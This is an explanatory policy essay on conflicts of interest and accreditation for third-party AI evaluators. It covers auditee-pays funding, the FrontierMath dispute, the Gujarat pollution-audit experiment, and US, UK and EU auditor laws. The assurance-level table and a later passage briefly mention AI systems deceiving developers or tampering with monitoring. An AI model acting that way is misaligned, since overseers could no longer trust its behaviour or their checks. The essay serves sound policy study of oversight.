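An evaluator with a conflict of interest can usually be lenient without lying. It can accept a weak explanation, decide against running another test or describe a serious problem as minor, and it may not notice that it is being lenient.

The most familiar conflict is that the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as "auditee pays". A developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, and other auditors will notice which firms get repeat business. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) reports that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives push findings towards what management wants.

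An evaluator that refuses the developer's money still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models and internal documents. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. METR's team inside Anthropic, for example, can see internal information only while Anthropic allows it, although Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

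Equity gives an evaluator a direct stake in the result. An evaluator who used to work for a developer and still holds $2 million of its shares would lose $100,000 if a bad report lowered the share price by 5%. Many of the people best qualified to evaluate advanced models have worked for the companies that make them, and they often can't sell shares in a private company at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit, but would let other members of the team hold them if they disclosed it. This compromise is meant to keep the pool of auditors from becoming too small.

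An evaluation company's shareholders can have their own interests in its findings. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026, but Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). The danger here would be that Goodfire judges OpenAI too harshly. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

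Job moves create a similar problem, because evaluators may hope to work for the company they are evaluating. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman writes that a member of the team that assessed Anthropic's research speed in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The team had accurately answered "No" to a standard question about whether any evaluator was working for the company at the same time, but the question was too narrow to cover job talks. METR deserves some credit if readers know about the talks only because it disclosed them.

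People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Bak-Coleman describes a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and a former OpenAI consultant who later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o. These evaluators may be lenient towards old colleagues or hold a grudge, but they also know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, or giving recent former employees a narrow technical task instead of having them lead the audit.

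In a small field, these connections are hard to avoid. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), noted that METR's former chief operating officer sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues list the same man as a member of AIUC. Many of their other co-authors also work for evaluators, so some of the people recommending more auditing would be paid to do it.

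Auditors that also sell advice may end up judging their own work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then tests them. If it reported the controls were poor, it would be criticising its own advice and risking its consulting income. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

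A narrow scope can mislead readers even if everything in the report is true. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited the period METR's investigators could examine to June 26 through July 13, 2026. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problems, and earlier incidents during training. METR listed these exclusions, but a reader who saw only the headline might think it had reviewed the whole incident. Developers who control the scope aren't always trying to obstruct the investigation, though. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps.

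A developer that can veto publication can distort the public record even when every report is honest. Suppose evaluators complete ten audits, seven favourable and three unfavourable. If developers block two of the unfavourable reports, seven of the eight published reports are favourable, or 88% instead of 70%. The possibility of a veto may also lead evaluators to soften their reports, even if developers never use it.

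### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written to measure how well AI models reason. It tests ability rather than safety, but the dispute over it involved several of these conflicts. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies progress in AI, announced the benchmark in November 2024, with problems contributed by more than 60 mathematicians.

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the FrontierMath benchmark, although an outside donor funded the pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the problems and could see both the questions and the solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

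Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. It asked before the November announcement but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model on December 20. That day, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated its paper with a sentence thanking OpenAI for its support, which The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes as a footnote in the fifth version. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

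Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was involved. Critics objected that contributors had worked on the test without knowing who would receive it, and that the public had believed no developer could see it. Epoch's contract is only a partial excuse, because it prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI in public, but Epoch later acknowledged that it could have told contributors the sponsor was an AI company.

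Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems and Epoch had kept a separate set private. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on a held-out set it was still developing. The two statements left it unclear whether a usable held-out set existed yet.

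Epoch then explained that it was finalising a set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer considered this a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to do the same. Other developers would not see the questions, so OpenAI would keep an advantage over them.

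Romer was right that withholding only the answers from a developer is a weaker safeguard than withholding the questions too. But cheating would still have taken OpenAI some effort, and nobody has shown that it cheated. The set was also so small that Epoch could have detected only a large inflation of the score. On 50 problems, a score of 25% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

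Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would not let Epoch test o3 independently. Epoch published its own result in April 2025, after OpenAI had released the model, and o3 scored about 10%. The released model differed from the version OpenAI had tested in December, and the set of problems had also changed, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false. Publishing the result shows that Epoch was willing to report a score its client would not have welcomed.

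Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and access to data from the start in future projects, and it now publishes a list of its funders and clients. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, its work with developers includes:

| Developer | Work | Year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath | 2024–25 |
| OpenAI | Audit of FrontierMath's data | 2026 |
| OpenAI | A verifier for FrontierMath's set of open problems | 2026 |
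| Google DeepMind | Joint report | 2024–25 |
| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluating its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath | 2026 |
| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark | 2024 |

Epoch has also worked for METR, the EU's AI Office, the British government and investment firms. It prefers projects whose results it can publish and considers whether it will have full control over what it writes. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, while Transluce holds no equity in AI developers.

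### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce these conflicts comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more heavily polluting factories have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

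The old system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify dishonest ones, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost up to about 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

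The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them into a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. They changed four things in this group:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- **Payment:** the auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund.
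- **Re-checks:** engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within about ten days, without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. They found that 29% of the audits there had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because much lower readings might have attracted attention.

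Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings under the old system averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the re-checks. The new system raised readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, removing at least half of this bias.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Duflo and colleagues also measured the factories' pollution about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, and the dirtiest factories had made most of the reductions. Those factories had the most to lose from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

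The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year. They also think the changes depended on each other. Higher pay alone, for example, would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor. And if factories still hired their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get work, even with re-checks. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

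### What would work with a handful of developers

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because collecting money from five or ten rich companies is simpler than collecting it from hundreds of factories. But if five developers split the budget equally, any one of them could cut it by 20% by leaving.

Random assignment would be harder because AI evaluators specialise. Any certified team could take the standard readings in Gujarat, but an expert on biological weapons can't replace one on deceptive models. A fund could draw at random from the qualified evaluators in each speciality, but if there were only two, the developer could guess who might come next and try to win favour with both. Evaluators with a stake in a rival developer would also have to drop out of the draw.

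The 20% re-check rate would be too low for AI evaluators. Each Gujarati auditor took many readings, so a dishonest one was likely to be caught eventually. An AI evaluator that does two audits a year, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, would go unchecked in 64% of years. Re-checking part of every audit would make more sense, for instance by regrading some of the transcripts.

Paying evaluators for accuracy would work only for some parts of an AI audit. If one team measures how often a model complies with a set of dangerous requests, a second team can repeat the measurement, and the two results should roughly agree. Nobody can measure the true chance of a catastrophe this way. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team's overall judgement, they might guess what that team would say and suppress their own doubts.

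Gujarat's audits were also required by law. A factory that failed to submit one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, although about 30% of eligible factories submitted none in a given year. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily could refuse an auditor it disliked. The factories cleaned up because they expected penalties, so even an honest audit would change little if nobody acted on the findings.

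### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the auditee pay, but recommend none because there is so little evidence. In January 2026 they called for progress towards an alternative by the end of that year.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer under audit | The money is available now | The developer can reward leniency |
| Voluntary industry fund | No single developer hires or dismisses the auditor | Developers can leave or influence the fund together |
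| Compulsory levy | Developers can't withdraw | It probably needs a law |
| Insurer | It loses money if it underestimates a risk | It cares only about losses it has insured |
| Regulator | It can combine payment with legal powers | It depends on public budgets and politics |
| Business customers | They rely on the results | Each can wait for others to pay |
| Philanthropy | It needs no payment from developers | A few donors may dominate |

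Koivula and Tlaie made the most detailed proposal for an industry fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at about $10–50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them. Five companies would together provide $50–250 million a year, which could pay for far more testing than the specialised non-profits do now.

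Under the fund, an auditor's income would no longer depend on satisfying one developer. Developers would still have a stake in how audits are done, since all of them might prefer cheap audits with a narrow scope. The makeup of the fund's board would therefore matter as much as the method of payment. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them.

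Insurers attract a lot of interest because they have a financial reason to want accurate audits. An insurer that accepts a flattering audit charges too little and loses money when something goes wrong. But this incentive stops at the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount from a $50 million accident as from a $10 billion catastrophe, so it has little reason to fund research into losses above the limit. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance gives developers little incentive unless they are legally liable for harm. An insurer that also sells certificates has a further conflict, because a stricter standard might mean fewer customers.

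Philanthropy has paid for much of the field so far. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support a large field, and evaluators can also become dependent on their donors. About $48 million of the $50 million in donations to Epoch with published amounts came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Bak-Coleman objects that donors to evaluators may own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also notes that many evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that worries about existential risk from AI. Donors with shares might prefer reassuring findings, while donors who fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. There is no good evidence on how often either preference has affected a result.

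### Limits on income from one client

Some professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The limit is meant to ensure that a firm can afford to lose any single client, so that it is under less pressure to please one.

These limits are hard to meet in a market with very few clients. Suppose an evaluator works only for five leading developers, which pay it equally. Each provides 20% of its income, so it breaks both limits however honest it is. It would have to earn at least a quarter of its income elsewhere to meet the 15% limit, and at least half to meet the 10% limit.

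The limits also favour large firms. An evaluator with a $2 million contract needs a total income of at least $13.3 million to stay within 15%, or $20 million to stay within 10%. A global consultancy would easily meet either limit, although the partner in charge might depend heavily on the contract. A specialist non-profit might have to turn the work down.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, at least at first. They also point out that evaluators could take on clients outside frontier AI or do other kinds of work. But consulting for the same developers would replace one conflict of interest with another.

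A limit on client fees can also miss other kinds of dependence. Transluce would have passed easily in 2025 because it had no income from developers as companies. If the limit had counted donations from a developer's staff as income from the developer, the 32% from Anthropic employees would have been more than double the higher threshold. METR's free credits would not count as fees either, and no percentage can measure how much an evaluator needs access.

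### The case for letting developers pay

The simplest argument for having developers pay for evaluations is that they create the risk and can afford the tests. Otherwise, donors and taxpayers would subsidise some of the world's richest companies. Developer fees could also let evaluators grow without waiting for a law or a new fund. Companies already pay their own financial auditors and penetration testers, and many people rely on the results despite past scandals.

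The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its conditions do not ban payment, but evaluators should refuse any reward that depends on their findings, have no other significant business with the developer and keep full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern the evaluators. The signatories also want developers to admit several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree, which would limit the influence of any one lenient evaluator.

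A contract could remove some of the remaining pressure by requiring the developer to pay the whole fee in advance, commit to several years of access and give up any right to block publication, except to redact specific secrets. The evaluator would then risk much less by publishing unfavorable results in the first year, though it would start to worry about renewal in the last year. The public would also need to know the fee and the terms. In the FrontierMath case, most critics objected less to OpenAI's money than to Epoch's silence about it and about what OpenAI received in return.

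The Gujarat audits are the main evidence against relying on safeguards while the auditee still pays the auditor. Auditors there filed false reports in 29% of audits despite certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification. However, they competed on price, did obscure work and faced few checks. METR and Epoch publish under their own names for readers who look for mistakes, and they could lose donors and staff if they became known for leniency. These are reasons to expect more honesty from them than from the Gujarat auditors, but the same reasons may not apply to a firm that produces confidential certificates in large numbers for clients who mainly want to pass.

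## How AI auditors would be registered, accredited or licensed

A business that receives a safety certificate for an AI model usually can't judge whether the firm that issued it is competent. As of the end of 2026, almost anyone can offer to audit an AI company. Three US states passed laws about AI auditing that year, but only one requires developers to commission audits.

### Four kinds of recognition

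| | Who receives it | What the issuer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A firm or person | Whether they have filed the required information |
| Personal certification | A person | Knowledge and experience, usually through an exam |
| Accreditation | An organisation | Competence, impartiality and working methods |
| Licensing | A firm or person | Whatever the law demands before they may work |

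People often use "registered", "accredited" and "licensed" interchangeably, and a law can combine features of more than one. California will soon require some AI auditors to register before they can work, as a licensing law would, but the law doesn't require the state to test their competence. A client who sees a registration number on an advertisement could easily assume that the state has tested the auditor.

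### How an accreditation chain works

In an accreditation scheme, somebody examines the auditor as well as the company being audited. Many industries already have such schemes. For AI, the main example is two standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC.

The first step is to write the standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what a company should have in place to manage AI responsibly, such as clear policies, named people in charge and regular risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what an audit firm needs before it certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001. For example, its auditors must know enough about AI, and the firm must manage its conflicts of interest.

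An accreditor, which in Britain is the national accreditation body, UKAS, then examines the audit firm. It reads the firm's procedures, checks its staff's qualifications and watches some of them carry out a real audit. If the firm passes, it can audit a developer and issue an accredited certificate, which normally lasts three years with a shorter check each year. The accreditor keeps checking the firm and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation, just as the firm can suspend or withdraw the developer's certificate.

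In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an accredited firm. But accredited auditors can only enforce what the standards contain, and ISO/IEC 42001 is about how a company manages AI. An auditor can award the certificate without testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The certificate is therefore some evidence that Anthropic has a proper process, but very little evidence about any particular Claude model.

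Accreditors also see only a small part of a firm's work. Suppose an audit firm does one audit in ten badly, and the accreditor watches two audits a year. Even if the firm takes no extra care on those days, the accreditor has only a 19% chance of seeing a bad audit that year. Auditors who know that someone is watching will probably be more careful, which would lower that chance.

### Voluntary standards for frontier AI

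AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is closer to the work of testing advanced models. The forum is the association that later wrote the open letter on embedded evaluators. At its public launch in San Diego, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* promised "a new standard for independent evaluations". AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access to the model and what it discloses. Readers who know that an evaluator followed the standard can be more confident that it worked on reasonable terms. But an evaluator working on good terms can still design a bad test, and following AEF-1 does not mean that it has passed an accreditor's examination.

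Brundage and colleagues note that people may use "audit" for both a three-week test and an investigation lasting years. They define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, and a few internal documents | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000–600,000 |
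| 2: Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, company records, and staff from several teams | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years | Every model, and any system or decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

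Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that only level 1 was ready, and they acknowledge that some other professions would not count it as an audit. They thought level 2 might be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. Level 4 might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China, but they consider it infeasible today.

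The levels also determine who could do the work. One small team could carry out a level 1 audit if it disclosed its conflicts of interest. Level 2 calls for an accredited organisation, and level 3 for several of them, with someone other than the developer paying. No accreditation scheme for this work appears to exist yet, so even the near-term goal depends on creating one. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so an evaluator could qualify to test biological risks without proving that it understands computer security.

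OpenAI, a developer, has also written guidance for evaluators. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, covers how to assess a model's capabilities and safeguards and how to check whether the results are valid. Evaluators may well find it useful, since OpenAI has a lot of experience with outside tests. But OpenAI shouldn't decide who qualifies as an evaluator, because it is one of the companies they judge.

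### What the state laws require

The four laws are very different, although advocates often mention them together.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who needs an audit** | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Who may audit** | A third party with experience in frontier AI safety | The state will designate some auditors as IVOs, but companies need not use them | Only registered auditors, for certain audits | Undecided |
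| **Conflict rules** | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result | The auditor must be independent, and pay can't depend on the result | No interests that impair independence, no job talks during the audit, and no auditing one's own work | Undecided |
| **Publication** | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Each IVO reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding | The state publishes auditors' details, but the audit report goes to the client | A study for legislators |
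| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones | Loss of IVO status | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | None |
| **Main date** | Audits begin January 1, 2028 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | Study due November 1, 2026 |

### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual audit of any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company that crosses these thresholds after the law takes effect has 90 days before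 the requirement applies.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish and follow a framework for deciding whether a model is dangerous and how to respond if it is. But the act lets the developer choose its own thresholds. If the developer sets the threshold for biological risk so high that none of its models could reach it, an auditor might truthfully report that the developer had complied. The auditor has more room to criticise the developer's public claims, because the same rules ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

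The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make it hard for the auditor to prove a finding that the developer later disputes.

The ban on financial interests covers a developer's stake in its auditor as well as an auditor's stake in the developer. Anthropic probably couldn't hire Goodfire for its Illinois audit while it held a stake in Goodfire. The rule wouldn't stop OpenAI from hiring Goodfire, although the audit report would have to list any conflicts of interest among the people involved.

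The developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials may request the report, but the developer can apply the same redactions to their copy. The act therefore does not guarantee that any official will see the findings the developer considers most sensitive.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that skipped its first audit would owe at most $1 million, which is about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost, so complying might not save it money, at least in the first year. But later violations could cost three times as much, and customers and journalists would notice that the report was missing. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and the act sets no penalty for auditors who do careless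 work.

### California and Virginia

California's two laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited. Under the text of CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so evaluators who only test models for dangerous abilities may not have to register.

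To register, an auditor files its contact details, its existing accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure, including the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The act requires auditors to assign people with the right skills to each audit, but auditors do not have to pass an exam to register.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more demanding. A firm can't audit a system that it helped to design, and it can't assign someone who had a relevant job at the client within the past 12 months. Nobody working on a covered audit may negotiate for a job with the client. That rule would have prohibited the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic if that assessment had counted as a covered audit. An earlier version also prohibited auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped that restriction, so an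 auditor can start job talks as soon as the audit is over.

Anyone, including an auditor's employees, can report misconduct to the agency. The agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The act treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its rules on independence and the content of reports, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

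Accounts of the other law, SB 813, differ on the state's role, partly because legislators rewrote it several times. In 2025 the bill would have had California's attorney general recognise private bodies that certified AI models. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the January 2026 version, which would have created a state commission on AI standards. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes California's final scheme as a licensing process for IVOs.

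The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs, an application process, and procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. Auditors can then apply to the agency for IVO status. The text doesn't create a commission or require auditors to have a licence. An auditor without IVO status can still work, as long as it registers when AB 1405 requires it, and no company has to hire an IVO.

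Designation is the closest these laws come to accreditation, because the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff and independence. But the laws don't specify whether the agency will observe IVOs at work or only read their applications. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers will be the IVOs' clients.

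LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records seven senators voting against SB 813 in January and none voting against the final version in August.

Virginia also retreated from its plan to license IVOs. VPAP's *HB797* (2026), an entry in a tracker of Virginia politics, describes a bill that would have created a state licence for them. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) only orders a study of whether the state should have a framework for IVOs. The commission had to report by November 1, 2026, and was required to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework. The Transparency Coalition hopes legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

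Illinois's audit requirement takes effect on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, a year before California has to open its register. Firms that no state has examined will therefore probably carry out the first compulsory audits.

### The federal draft and the White House accord

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that would make audits compulsory and require auditors to be licensed. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would need an audit twice a year, or more often if CAISI's director asked. CAISI would license the IVOs and receive their reports. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the IVOs "state-licensed", but DLA Piper's account of the section makes clear that the licences would be federal.

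An IVO under the draft would do more than an Illinois auditor. It would verify that the developer had complied with the law and also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. A developer with a very lenient threshold could therefore fail the audit. But CAISI, which is very small, would need enough experts to decide which auditors could make such judgements.

The draft also contains a clause that would restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passed it, the clause might displace some of the state rules before they had produced much evidence. The clause has opponents in the states and in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Obernolte and Trahan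 later introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill has not become law.

Meanwhile, the White House has obtained voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with four commitments but no dates. The administration's AI task force then agreed on deadlines with the companies, which the White House published on December 3. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. By December 31, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet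 to review compliance.

The accord does not define who qualifies as an external auditor, and the companies have set no date for finishing the audits. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with either a very good specialist or an accounting firm that had never tested an AI model. The public will need to know which auditors the companies chose, and on what terms, to judge whether the promise is meaningful.

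The deadline will also strain a small workforce. If all six companies wanted level 2 audits in 2027, they would need six teams with skills in AI testing, security and corporate governance, each for several months. METR has only about 35 staff.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government has been more cautious about accreditation. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, compared three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying or registering professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It concluded that professional certification was the most promising first step. Accreditors assess firms against standards, and the government thought the technical standards for AI assurance were still too immature for accreditation to guarantee good work.

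The government also considered it too early to certify individuals. It planned to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an AI assurance professional needs. Exams could follow. Waiting could help Britain avoid building poor methods into an official scheme, but in the meantime clients have little help choosing between the hundreds of firms already selling AI assurance there.

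The European Union created demand for AI evaluators before deciding who would qualify. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent outside evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. Evaluators should have relevant expertise, experience in testing models and good information security. Developers should give them appropriate access, but the code does not specify how much that is in practice.

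It also lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that sets demanding criteria might find that nobody qualifies.

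In the summer of 2026, the EU's AI Office was still working out how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the subject, planned for July 15. It sought, among others, people with a record of high-quality model evaluations. These people know the most about the subject, and they would also have to meet whatever requirements the office adopted.

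### Who would benefit from the rules

Most of these proposals involve the same conflict of interest. Compulsory audits give auditors paying customers, and accreditation can keep out competitors. Evaluators run the AI Evaluator Forum, helped to define the four assurance levels and will help California's agency write its criteria. Accountants gained an exemption from parts of AB 1405. These interests are a good reason to ask auditors for evidence that a rule would improve audits as well as increase demand for them. They don't make the proposals wrong, since AI companies also have a financial interest and would save money if legislators rejected the proposals.

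### Whether it is too early

Business groups have argued that states are acting before anyone knows what a good AI audit looks like. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) provides evidence for her premise. It is the first joint guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it leaves out adversarial testing and tests of AI agents, which are central to judging the most advanced models.

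BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* replies that auditors can use ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside traditional financial audits. The standard separates the roles of the organisation responsible for a system, the people who measure it, the party that commissions the review and the practitioner who carries it out. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it would benefit if people accepted this argument. The paper also concedes in its title that the framework still needs "the right content". ISAE 3000 covers how to gather evidence and report a conclusion, but not how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task.

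Both sides are right about different parts of an audit. An experienced auditor can already check whether a company followed its own release procedure or kept the records it promised, and Illinois mostly requires this kind of work. Judging whether an AI agent would deceive its developer is much harder, and an accreditor would struggle to say which firms can do it. This is a reason to accredit auditors for the established tasks first and add the harder ones as methods improve. AB 1405 allows for some of this uncertainty by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist.

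Rules could also drive out small evaluators by charging fees. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), California's agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5–10 million a year to run. The enacted law allows fees that cover the reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and split a cost of that size, each would owe $50,000–100,000 a year. A global consultancy could easily afford that, but a non-profit with five employees might stop doing covered audits. If 524 firms registered, the number in Britain's assurance market, each would owe about $10,000–19,000 a year.

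The final scheme may cost less than that estimate, and the state could charge small firms less. Brundage and colleagues also expect small specialists to work as subcontractors on audits led by larger firms. Small firms wouldn't necessarily be better off without rules, because clients that can't judge quality will often choose a well-known firm. Accreditation would let an unknown evaluator show that it had passed the same examination as its larger rivals.

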